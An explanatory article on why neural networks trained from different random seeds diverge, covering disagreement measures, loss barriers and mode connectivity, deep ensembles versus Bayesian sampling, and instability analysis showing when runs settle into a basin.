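# How Early Randomness in Training Makes Neural Networks Diverge: Evidence from Deep Ensembles and the Loss Landscape

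## Why two runs of the same recipe differ, and how the difference is measured

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets those weights from examples. Training uses random numbers in several places. If we train the same network twice on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random numbers, the two results will usually be about equally accurate but will give different answers to many individual inputs.

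In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer ResNet, a common type of image classifier, 100 times on CIFAR-10. This benchmark contains small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The networks averaged about 90.0% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.26 percentage points between runs, but pairs of networks gave different labels to an average of 10.7% of the test images.

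A *run* is one complete training of a network with its own random choices, and a number called the *random seed* fixes those choices. Since 2019, researchers have studied when in training two runs diverge and how small a difference is enough to make them do so. They have also studied how useful this divergence is for a *deep ensemble*, which averages the predicted probabilities of several networks trained from different seeds. Most of the early experiments used small image classifiers.

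Those classifiers are about equally accurate from run to run, but that is less safe to assume for other models. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) report 186 experiments with 100 random seeds each. Their time series forecasting models produced nearly three times as many badly underperforming runs as their image classifiers. Even where accuracy varies only slightly between runs, it gives little idea of how far apart two networks are.

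### Stochastic gradient descent

Training uses a *loss*, a number that is high when the network's predictions are bad. For classifiers, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label, averaged over examples. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of −log(0.1), about 2.3. A well-trained one has a loss near zero on its training data.

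The gradient of the loss is the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way reduces it. Computing the gradient over the whole training set at every step would be expensive. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) therefore estimates it from a small random batch of examples:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L_B(w(t))

Here w(t) is the list of all weights at step t, L_B is the average loss on the current batch B, ∇ denotes the gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. One pass through the training data is an *epoch*. In the CIFAR-10 experiment above, each batch held 512 images, so an epoch took about 98 steps and 500 epochs took roughly 49,000. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a difference that enters at step 10 affects every later gradient in some form.

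### What is random in training

The starting weights are the most familiar source of randomness. Before the first step, the training program draws each weight from a distribution, often a bell curve centred on zero whose width depends on how many inputs the layer has.

The second source is data order. The program shuffles the training examples, usually at every epoch, so two runs compute their thousandth gradient on different images. The third is augmentation, which randomly alters each example, for instance by cropping an image or flipping it left to right. This literature refers to data order and augmentation together as *SGD noise*. Some networks also contain random operations. The best known is dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step.

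*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) uses separate seeds for starting weights, data order and augmentation. If the augmentation seed stays fixed while the order seed varies, the network trains on the same altered images in a different order. If all three seeds are fixed, repeated runs produce the same network.

That last claim depends on the machine, because hardware rounding is also a source of randomness. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00 after rounding, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, which brings the total to 1.01 after rounding. Graphics processors (GPUs) split a sum over many parallel threads, which can finish in a different order each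 time. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues trace the randomness of hardware and software tools to this effect. They also note that shuffling the data changes the order of these sums, and therefore the rounding.

The individual errors are tiny. In one test of a GPU library, Summers and Dinneen found a difference of 0.003% in the output of a single operation. No seed controls this randomness, so researchers can only switch it off, which in their case made training about 15% slower. Google's TPU chips are deterministic by design.

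### Distance between weights and distance between predictions

Two trained networks can be far apart in two different senses. The first is distance in *weight space*, where each point is one possible setting of all the weights. For a ResNet-20, a standard small network for CIFAR-10, this space has about 274,000 dimensions, one for each weight. Researchers measure how far apart two networks are in this space by the straight-line distance between their points or by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

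The second concerns *function space*, where each point is the function a network computes, that is, its predictions on all possible inputs. No one can check every input, so researchers use the test set instead.

Two networks can be far apart in weight space and still compute the same function. Many networks use neurons that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights going into such a neuron and halving all the weights coming out changes the network's position in weight space but not the function it computes. Because of symmetries like this one, a large distance between weights is weak evidence that two networks behave differently, and experiments on diverging runs generally measure distance in both weight space and function space.

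### Disagreement and its normalisation

The simplest distance in function space is *disagreement*, the share of test inputs on which two networks predict different labels. For N test inputs,

disagreement = (1/N) × (number of inputs x with f(x) ≠ f′(x))

where f(x) and f′(x) are the labels the two networks predict. Some authors use the name "churn". The measure ignores confidence: a network that moves from 51% to 49% on a label counts as having changed its mind, and one that moves from 99% to 51% does not.

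A more serious problem with raw disagreement is that it depends on accuracy. Two networks with error rates p and p′ can disagree on at most a fraction p + p′ of the inputs, because they agree whenever both are right. If each has 1% error, they can disagree on at most 2% of inputs, but if each has 30% error, they can disagree on up to 60%. Raw disagreement is therefore a poor measure of similarity when comparing networks of different accuracy.

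One remedy is to ask how much two networks with these error rates would disagree if their errors were independent. There are two ways for them to disagree. Either one is right and the other wrong, which happens with probability p(1−p′) + p′(1−p), or both are wrong, with probability pp′, and they pick different wrong labels. With K classes there are K−1 wrong labels. If each is equally likely, two wrong networks coincide with probability 1/(K−1) and differ with probability (K−2)/(K−1). Adding up,

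Z = p(1−p′) + p′(1−p) + pp′(K−2)/(K−1)

*Normalised disagreement* is the observed disagreement divided by Z, so a value of 0 means identical predictions and 1 means uncorrelated errors.

If two networks each have 8% error on a ten-class problem, the first two terms of Z give 2 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.1472, the third gives 0.0064 × 8/9 ≈ 0.0057, and Z is about 15.3%. If the two disagree on 9% of the test inputs, their normalised disagreement is 0.09/0.153, or 0.59. Summers and Dinneen's ResNets have a similar value: with 10% error, Z is about 18.9%, and 10.7% disagreement normalises to 0.57. We would expect values well below 1, since some images are hard for every network and errors tend to concentrate on them.

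Two papers with Stanislav Fort as first author use this formula, and they are easy to confuse because people cite both as "Fort et al. 2020". *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared independently initialised networks. It divided their disagreement by the error rate of one network and used the formula for Z to draw an upper limit on its plots. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) varied the moment at which two runs separate and divided their disagreement by Z.

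There are further variants. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists a min-max version, which places the observed value between the smallest and largest disagreement that the error rates permit. It also lists Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between human raters. The choice matters a good deal, as the pair with 8% error and 9% disagreement shows:

| Measure | This pair | Same error rates, independent errors |
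|---|---|---|
| Raw disagreement | 9% | 15.3% |
| Divided by one network's error rate | 1.13 | 1.91 |
| Divided by Z | 0.59 | 1 |
| Min-max version | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa (1 = full agreement; balanced classes) | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Kappa barely changes between the two columns because it corrects for the agreement expected from raters whose labels are unrelated. Two accurate classifiers agree far more often than that, even when their errors are unrelated. Dividing by Z is more informative for judging whether two runs found the same solution. Papers that use different corrections may report 1.1 and 0.6 for the same pair of networks.

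### Loss barriers and basins

Disagreement compares two finished networks by what they do. One can also ask what lies between them in weight space. Imagine the loss as a landscape, with a position for each setting of the weights and a height for the loss there. Take two trained networks with weights w_A and w_B, and walk from one to the other in a straight line by mixing their weights, (1−λ)w_A + λw_B, with λ running from 0 to 1. Every point on the way is a network of its own, whose loss one can measure. The *loss barrier* is the largest rise along the way:

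barrier = max over λ of L((1−λ)w_A + λw_B) − ½(L(w_A) + L(w_B))

This form goes back to *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020), which applied it to the error rate instead of the loss. It is still used, for example in *BUMP* (2026). *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) instead subtracts, at each λ, the average of the two end losses, weighted in the same proportions as the two networks. The two definitions give the same barrier if the ends have equal loss. If one end has loss 0.2 and the other 0.4, and the loss rises linearly between them, the first definition gives a barrier of 0.1 and the second gives none.

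When the barrier is about zero, the two networks are *linearly mode connected*. Frankle and colleagues evaluated 30 evenly spaced mixtures and counted a rise in error of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier.

A *basin* is a low-loss region whose solutions are joined by straight low-loss lines. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) describes it as a convex set, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Fort et al. (October 2020) define two networks as being in the same basin if there is no loss barrier on the line between them. This definition can also be used to identify when in training a run's final basin is fixed. A network is *stable to SGD noise* at a given step if copies trained from that step with different data orders and augmentations end in the same basin.

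Many papers say "mode" where this text says "basin", but they don't always mean the same thing by it. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan use "mode" for a distinct function, while *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) uses it for a minimum in weight space.

### A toy example with one weight

A toy network has a single weight w and the loss L(w) = (w² − 1)²/4. The loss is zero at w = −1 and w = +1, with a hump of height 0.25 between them at w = 0. The slope of the loss is w³ − w, so gradient descent with step size 0.5 replaces w with 1.5w − 0.5w³ at each step.

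One run starts with a weight of +0.001 and another with −0.001. Near zero the cubic term is negligible, so each step multiplies the weight by about 1.5. The first run is at 0.058 after ten steps, 0.42 after fifteen and 0.9999 after twenty. The second reaches the same values with a minus sign. The difference between the two weights has grown from 0.002 to about 2. Both runs have a loss of almost zero, and the barrier between them is 0.25.

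The effect of the same push, a shift of −0.002, depends on when it occurs in the first run. At the start, it takes the weight from +0.001 to −0.001, and the run ends at −1. After one step, when the weight is 0.0015, the push still flips its sign. After two steps, when the weight is 0.00225, the push leaves it barely positive, and the run still ends at +1. Once the weight is near 1, the push moves it to 0.998, and the next step brings it back to within 0.00001 of 1.

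This illustration shows only that timing can matter. Real networks have hundreds of thousands of weights or more, fresh noise at every step, and no single dividing point that anyone can write down. Experiments are needed to find out whether timing matters in practice and how early in training the outcome is settled.

The toy example also shows that two networks can compute the same function even when a barrier separates them. Suppose the weight belongs to a tiny network that multiplies its input by w twice, so that its output is w²x. Then w = +1 and w = −1 give the same function, despite the barrier of 0.25 between them.

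### Curved paths around the barrier

With one weight, every path from −1 to +1 crosses the hump. With a second weight v and the loss (w² + v² − 1)²/4, a path can avoid it. The straight line from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) still passes through the origin, where the loss is 0.25, but the circle of radius 1 also connects the two solutions, and the loss is zero everywhere on it.

In 2018 two groups independently found that real networks have paths of this kind. Garipov and colleagues trained two networks from different starting weights and held both fixed. They placed a third point midway between them and connected the three with two straight segments. Then they trained only the middle point, at each step picking a random position on the path and moving the middle point to lower the loss there. Training loss and test error stayed nearly constant along the resulting path. Test error on CIFAR-10 rose much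 higher along the straight line between the two trained networks, reaching 90% for a VGG-16, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes, and 80% and 66% for two kinds of residual network.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, used a method from molecular physics to find low-loss paths between solutions. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between two solutions and moved each one downhill in loss, but only at right angles to the path, so that it could not slide back towards the ends. Where the loss between neighbours was still high, they inserted more networks. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the average training loss was 0.016 at the solutions and 0.032 at the highest point of the path, compared with 2.3 for an untrained network, and test error rose from 8.5% to 8.9%. The rises were larger for shallow networks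 and on the harder CIFAR-100 benchmark. For a small one-layer network on CIFAR-10, error rose from 21.4% to 23.6%. The 2-point threshold of Frankle and colleagues is roughly the size of the rises along these curved paths.

Draxler and colleagues concluded that the solutions are better thought of as points in one connected low-loss region than as the floors of separate valleys. Two solutions can still be separated by a loss barrier as defined above, because that barrier is measured along the straight line between them, while "essentially no barriers" refers to the best path one can find. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues picture the low-loss region as a network of intersecting high-dimensional basins, so a path between two basins has to bend through an intersection.

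Networks along a path of nearly constant loss can still compute different functions. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of one endpoint with those of a network further along the curve. Once that network was about 40% of the way along, the average was as accurate as the average of the two independently trained endpoints. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan found that accuracy stayed roughly constant along a similar path, while agreement with the original solutions' predictions varied.

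## Independently initialised networks compared with variations on a single solution

Averaging the predictions of two networks helps only where they differ. Suppose two networks give the correct label of an image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, an average of 1.20. If we average the probabilities first, we get 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69. The loss of the averaged prediction is lower than the average of the two losses unless both networks give the correct label the same probability, in which case they are equal. An ensemble of near-copies therefore takes several times as much compute as one network but performs almost no better.

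### Deep ensembles and the Bayesian alternative

The simplest way to get different networks is to train again with another random seed. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, used this to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. They trained several networks (five by default), each on the whole training set with its own random starting weights and data order, and averaged the predicted probabilities. On ImageNet, a benchmark of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the error rate fell from 22.2% for one network to 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten.

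Bagging, an older way to make ensemble members differ, gives each member its own random sample of the training data. The sample is as large as the training set but can repeat examples, so it includes only about 63% of the training examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse. They reasoned that a neural network has many local optima, so random starting weights already make the members differ, and bagging only leaves each member with less data.

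Theory favoured a different approach, the Bayesian neural network, in which the weights have a probability distribution instead of a single value. The training data turn a *prior*, a distribution chosen before seeing any data, into a *posterior*, which gives more probability to weight settings that explain the data well. The prediction is an average over the whole posterior. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it. Variational inference fits a simple distribution, usually a bell curve for each weight, to the posterior. Monte Carlo dropout keeps randomly deleting units after training and averages the predictions over many such deletions.

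In practice, ensembles usually did better. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared the methods on images that they had blurred, darkened or otherwise corrupted in 80 ways. They scored each method by the squared error between its predicted probabilities and the true label, known as the Brier score, for which lower is better. The medians over the corrupted sets were:

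| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 0.733 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 0.754 |
| Variational inference | 0.363 | not run |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 0.667 |

Ten networks have ten times as many weights as one, so the ensemble's advantage might come from its size. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of filters in the single network and the dropout network, but neither improved on strongly corrupted images. They also found that an ensemble of five networks gave most of the gain. However, on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, variational inference held up best under strong distortion.

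Balaji Lakshminarayanan is an author of both papers, but Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön independently reached a similar ranking in 2019 on computer vision tasks. The result was puzzling because deep ensembles, which use no Bayesian inference and whose members differed only in their random seeds, outperformed methods designed to capture uncertainty.

### One peak or several

Fort and colleagues proposed an explanation in their December 2019 paper on ensembles. The posterior of a neural network has many separate peaks. Popular approximations to it describe the region around one peak, sometimes in detail, while a deep ensemble has one point on each of several peaks. If the networks around one peak make similar predictions, averaging over them achieves little.

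To test this, they measured how much predictions vary around one solution and between independent runs. They trained three networks on CIFAR-10: a small convolutional network that reached 64% accuracy, a medium one that reached 71%, and a ResNet-20 that reached 90%. They repeated some of the experiments with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The two weaker networks were far below the standard of the time, but the results don't depend on them, because the gap between independent runs and variations on one run was widest for the stronger networks and the harder datasets.

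*Checkpoints*, copies of the weights saved at intervals during a run, were similar to each other within a single run, both in their weights and in their predictions. The final weights of runs with different seeds were almost at right angles to each other, and the predictions of any two of these runs differed by about as much as those of any other two.

Two sets of random starting weights are nearly perpendicular before training begins, because in a space of 274,000 dimensions the cosine between two random directions is typically within about 0.002 of zero. The right angles between trained networks' weights therefore show only that training does not bring them together. The disagreement in predictions is stronger evidence that the networks differ.

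*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found the same pattern with the same two measures. It compares four independently trained networks on MNIST with a BatchEnsemble, a more efficient design whose members share most of their weights and differ only by small multipliers. The independent networks disagreed substantially and had dissimilar weights. The BatchEnsemble members' weights had a cosine similarity of about 1, and the members almost never disagreed, even on distorted or unfamiliar images.

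### Four ways to vary one solution

Checkpoints are a crude stand-in for a Bayesian approximation, so Fort and colleagues also generated new networks around a finished one in four ways.

Random-direction sampling picks a random direction in weight space, moves the trained weights along it by various distances and examines the network at each point. It assumes nothing about the shape of the region around the solution. Dropout sampling switches off a random part of the trained network, so each sample gives a slightly different function.

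The other two methods use the weights from the last stretch of training, while SGD is still changing them. The diagonal Gaussian method computes each weight's mean and standard deviation over that stretch, then draws each weight independently from the Gaussian they define. This ignores correlations between weights. If one weight tends to rise when another falls, independent draws will often raise both. The low-rank Gaussian method finds the few directions along which the weight vector varied most and draws random combinations of them, so the weights in each sample shift together as they did in training.

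Fort and colleagues first compared the samples with a t-SNE plot, which shows each network's predictions as a point in two dimensions. The samples stayed close to the run they came from and never overlapped with another run. Such plots preserve which points are near each other but distort longer distances, so they cannot show how much more two runs differ than two samples from one run.

### Diversity against accuracy

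Disagreement alone does not identify useful ensemble members, because it also rises when a network becomes less accurate. Fort and colleagues therefore plotted each sampled network by its accuracy, a, and its disagreement with a reference solution divided by its error rate, 1 − a. A useful ensemble member scores high on both measures.

They added two idealised curves to show what values to expect. The upper curve assumes that the sampled network makes its errors independently of the reference. The disagreement between the two networks is then Z, as defined earlier, with error rates 1 − a and 1 − a*, where a* is the accuracy of the reference.

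The lower curve assumes that the sampled network is the reference plus random damage. Each of its labels changes, with probability p, to one of the other C − 1 classes, where C is the number of classes. A correct label stays correct with probability 1 − p, and a wrong one becomes correct with probability p/(C − 1). The accuracy is therefore

a = a*(1 − p) + (1 − a*) p/(C − 1)

Solving for p, which is also the disagreement, gives

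p = (C − 1)(a* − a)/(C a* − 1)

For a reference with 90% accuracy on ten classes, the two curves, after division by the error rate, have these values:

| Accuracy of the sampled network | Lower curve (random damage) | Upper curve (independent errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 1.89 |
| 85% | 0.38 | 1.56 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 1.39 |
| 10% (guessing) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The lower curve starts at zero because a damaged copy that has lost no accuracy has not changed. The curves meet at 10% accuracy, where the sampled network does no better than chance and its labels are unrelated to the reference network's.

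On this plot, samples from all four methods fell along a curve. Near the reference they were accurate and almost identical to it, and they disagreed with it more only as they became less accurate. Independently trained networks combined high accuracy with high disagreement, which none of the four methods did. These networks still did not reach the upper curve, so even separate runs share some errors.

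The lower curve is not a strict minimum. If only correct labels changed, the disagreement would be a* − a, slightly less than the formula gives. In practice, the samples disagreed more than the curve predicts. Fort and colleagues let correct labels change with probability p₊ and wrong ones with probability p₊ raised to a power e, and the best fit for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 was e = 0.22. (The paper's equations for this case have the left-hand sides for accuracy and disagreement swapped.) At that value, a disturbance that changes 5% of the correct labels changes about 52% of the wrong ones. The higher rate for wrong labels is plausible, since a network is usually less sure of the answers it gets wrong. It also means that much of the diversity around a single solution comes from swapping one wrong answer for another.

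### Predictions on unfamiliar images

The plot compares each sample with one reference, but an ensemble depends on how much its members differ from one another. Fort and colleagues drew five networks by each method, averaged their predictions into p̄, and measured how far each member's prediction p_m was from that average:

divergence = Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ p̄)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. Fort and colleagues call the result the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but their printed formula omits the usual division of the sum by the number of members, so the ratios between methods are more informative than the values themselves.

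They applied this measure to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, a set of photos of house numbers. CIFAR-10 has only animals and vehicles, so every label these networks can give is wrong, and the best prediction is one with low confidence. An ensemble's average prediction can have low confidence even if its members' predictions do not. If five networks each give 99% probability to a different class, the average gives each of those classes about 20%. If all five give 99% to the same class, the average is just as overconfident.

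| Source of the five networks | Divergence on SVHN | Relative to independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.384 | 1 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 | 0.40 |
| Checkpoints within one run | 0.153 | 0.40 |
| Low-rank Gaussian | 0.087 | 0.23 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 | 0.09 |

The diagonal Gaussian is the closest of these to common variational methods, and its samples were about eleven times less diverse than independent runs. Samples taken along random directions were as diverse as the checkpoints of a whole run, which suggests that fitting a Gaussian to recent training steps confines the samples to a region where the networks are especially similar.

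Independent runs also diverged most on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, by a larger margin over the other methods than on clean images. Fort and colleagues took this to explain the results of Ovadia and colleagues. This inference is reasonable, but the experiment did not vary diversity while holding everything else fixed.

### Combining the two

Combining local sampling with training new networks should help if the two capture different kinds of variation. Fort and colleagues trained several networks from different seeds, sampled around each, and averaged all the predictions. On CIFAR-10 with the medium network, the combination outperformed either method alone, and ensembling contributed more than local sampling. The same pattern held on ImageNet, where sampling along random directions was the best of the local methods.

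Later work found that this result holds only for small ensembles. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, trained each of their models 30 times, on images, text and molecules, and built ensembles of up to 20 members. They ranked five methods from 1 (best) to 5 by the log-probability each gave to the correct answers. One of the five was SWAG, which samples around each solution from a Gaussian whose covariance has diagonal and low-rank parts.

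| Members | Average rank, plain networks | Average rank, with SWAG sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

With ten or more members, plain ensembles were the best of the five. Local sampling remained slightly better at recognising unfamiliar inputs but made worse predictions on ordinary ones. Narrowing the Gaussians improved the ensemble in nearly every case that Jordahn and colleagues tried on the two CIFAR datasets. They suspect that the approximations are too crude, or that tuning each member separately is a mistake. Either way, the benefit of describing each peak in detail shrinks as the number of peaks grows.

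### Equal loss, different predictions

The low-loss paths between solutions could count against this account, because two solutions in one connected region of low loss may be the same solution in different places. Fort and colleagues tested this by building paths with a procedure from *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (Fort and Jastrzebski, 2019), which simplifies the chain method of Draxler and colleagues. The procedure starts with intermediate points on the straight line between two trained networks and moves each point downhill in loss, but only at right angles to that line.

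The predictions changed along this path even though accuracy held steady. In an earlier experiment with a small network on CIFAR-10, Fort and Jastrzebski found that the predicted labels changed steadily up to the middle of the path and then stopped. The path also bent in one direction in its first half and in a nearly perpendicular direction in its second.

They picture the low-loss region as a set of intersecting wedges, each extending far in most directions and thin in the rest. Each wedge corresponds to one family of functions, and a path between two solutions follows one wedge to an intersection, then continues along the other. This fits the finding of Garipov and colleagues that ensembling the starting network with one less than halfway along a connecting curve worked as well as ensembling it with the network at the far end.

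Loss is therefore a poor indicator of whether two networks compute the same function, and distance in weight space is not much better, because networks sampled around one solution could lie far from it and still make nearly the same predictions.

### Can a single run visit several solutions?

All of these local methods stay near one solution. A sampler that could leave it might collect different functions using the compute of a single run. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) aim to do this in *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning*. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods sample from a distribution by moving through it in random steps. The stochastic gradient version adds noise to each SGD step so that the weights keep moving and, in the long run, visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

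In practice, the ordinary sampler gets stuck. Zhang and colleagues tested it on an artificial distribution with 25 peaks, and four samplers run in parallel found only four peaks between them. They then varied the step size in cycles. Each cycle starts with large steps that can carry the weights out of their current region, then the steps shrink so that the sampler settles and collects networks. With this schedule, it found all 25 peaks.

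On CIFAR-100, twelve networks from four cycles of one training run formed four clusters in weight space, and error rose sharply along the straight line between networks from neighbouring cycles. Averaging the predictions of such networks gave 20.5% error, against 23.0% for a single network trained by SGD with momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous one. Combining four independent cyclical runs lowered the error to 19.2% but took four times as much computation.

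Fort and colleagues ran the published code with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using three cycles of 50 epochs, and compared networks from different cycles with networks from independent runs. The independent runs were more diverse on both datasets, and the difference was statistically significant. The cyclical sampler did well in absolute terms, and they attribute the remaining gap to the starting weights that its cycles share. Together with the error spikes, this suggests that two networks can have a barrier between them and still be more alike than networks from separate runs.

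*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) complicates this comparison. It used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which computes every gradient on the full training set and, given enough time, samples from the true posterior. The CIFAR-10 experiment used as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities on test images, a single run of the sampler varied nearly as much as several runs pooled together, but some of the weights differed strongly between runs.

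A single connected region can therefore contain very different functions, and a sampler can reach them without a new initialisation. Fort and colleagues found the weakness in low-compute approximations that stay close to one solution, and it need not apply to every method that starts from one place. The 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes their explanation in terms of distinct solutions separated by high-loss barriers. Those barriers do lie along the straight lines between solutions, but the description leaves out the curved low-loss paths that connect them.

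The samples of Izmailov and colleagues also outperformed an ensemble of 50 networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, in accuracy and log-likelihood. On corrupted images they did worse than the ensemble, and at high corruption they did worse than a single network. Diversity therefore cannot be the whole reason deep ensembles hold up under corruption, since the samples were very diverse and did not hold up. But the ensemble's predictions were closer to the sampler's than those of variational inference were, which supports the view that an ensemble is a rough Bayesian average.

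### Only the two ends of training

In the main experiments by Fort and colleagues, the independent networks differed in starting weights and data order from the first step, though an appendix separates the effects of the two. The samples around a single solution shared all or nearly all of their training. Two networks can also share only part of their training and then diverge, which falls between these two cases.

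The cyclical sampler's cycles share a starting point and some history, and its networks were less diverse than those from independent runs. But each cycle also restarts with large steps, which ordinary training does not do, so the result does not show when ordinary runs diverge. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), part of a later line of work that builds ensembles inside one basin, does not show this either. Finding out when runs diverge requires copying a network partway through training, giving the copies different SGD noise from that step on, and repeating this for many different steps.

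## Copies of one network trained with different data orders

Frankle and colleagues ran this experiment in their paper on linear mode connectivity, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020. They call the method *instability analysis*.

### The procedure

1. Draw random starting weights and train the network for k steps.
2. Copy the weights, which gives two identical networks.
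3. Train both copies for the remaining T − k steps, where T is the length of a full run. Each copy gets its own data order and augmentation.
4. Measure the error barrier on the straight line between the two copies' final weights, using 30 evenly spaced mixtures.

Frankle and colleagues call this barrier the network's *instability* at step k. If two copies of a ResNet-20 have 8.2% and 8.4% error and the worst mixture has 9.0%, the instability is 0.7 percentage points, and the network counts as stable under their 2-point threshold. They averaged each figure over three runs for each of three sets of starting weights.

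The value of k sets how much of their training the copies share. At k = 0 they share only their starting weights, and at k = T they are the same network, so the barrier between them is zero. Every network therefore becomes stable at some point, and repeating the procedure for many values of k shows how early this happens.

### When networks become stable

With k = 0, only LeNet was stable. Frankle and colleagues trained this small network of 266,000 weights on MNIST, and its error rose by less than one percentage point along the line. The result agrees with the only earlier example of linear mode connectivity. In 2019, Nagarajan and Kolter trained simple MNIST networks from the same starting weights on separate parts of the data and found that test error stayed constant along straight paths between them.

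For the other four networks, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing, which is 90% on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on ImageNet. Different data orders and augmentations can therefore lead two runs to different basins even when they start from identical weights.

The barrier then shrank as k grew, until all the networks were stable:

| Network | Data | Stable from | Share of training | Test error at that point | Final test error |
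|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | the start | 0% | untrained | 1.7% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | about 55% | 24% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | about 33% | 22% |

For ResNet-20, 2,000 steps is about five passes through the training images. VGG-16 needed half as many steps although it has more than fifty times as many weights, so size alone does not determine how many steps a network needs. Both ImageNet networks took much longer, but they also differed from the CIFAR-10 networks in batch size, learning rate and task, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) cites earlier work that found training is more stable with lower learning rates, larger batches and a gradual warm-up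 of the learning rate.

The times in the table are for test error. On LeNet, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, training error gave nearly the same times. On ResNet-50 the barrier in training error disappeared later than the barrier in test error, and on Inception-v3 it did not fall below the threshold anywhere in the range that Frankle and colleagues studied. One possible reason is that trained networks make fewer mistakes on their training images, so the same error in a mixture is a larger rise there. Suppose two copies have 24% test error and 20% training error, and the worst mixture has 25% on both sets. The rise is 1 point on the test images, which counts as stable, and 5 points on the training images, which does not. The claim that SGD noise stops mattering after 16% of training therefore holds for Inception-v3 only on test images. SGD minimises the training loss, and by that measure an ImageNet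 network may settle into a basin later than the test-error times suggest.

Later experiments on the smaller datasets have reproduced the early drop in the barrier. Fort and colleagues found in October 2020 that it fell close to zero within two to five epochs for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab saw the same effect in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025), with a ResNet-20 and with a much deeper ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. Researchers now use the same design to study other questions. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls it a forked-run experiment, in which the copies may differ in any single factor, and describes linear mode connectivity as a standard way to compare the results.

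### The effect of shorter training

Increasing k changes the network that gets copied, but it also gives the copies fewer training steps in which to drift apart. The barrier might shrink for that reason alone.

Copies made at a later step k have fewer training steps left and spend less time at a high learning rate, because the normal schedule divides the rate by ten after 32,000 steps and again after 48,000. Frankle and colleagues tested whether this explains why later copies are more stable, using ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. They trained every copy for the full T steps, whatever the value of k, and restarted the learning rate schedule from the beginning. The instability was indistinguishable from that in the original experiment, so the stability of later copies comes from the state of the network at step k rather than from the shorter time at a high learning rate.

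For ResNet-20, the copies' shorter training time was never a serious concern at the point where the network becomes stable. Copies made at step 2,000 still have 61,000 of the 63,000 steps left, and the control adds only 2,000. The control would be more informative for ResNet-50, which becomes stable a fifth of the way through training, but Frankle and colleagues did not run it on the ImageNet networks.

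### How far training has come by then

Early stability is interesting partly because it appears well before the networks finish learning. At that point, according to the table, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 still make about three times as many mistakes as they will at the end of training, and ResNet-50 makes more than twice as many. All of them already do much better than random guessing, however, so the basin becomes fixed after the network has learned a good deal but before it has learned most of the details.

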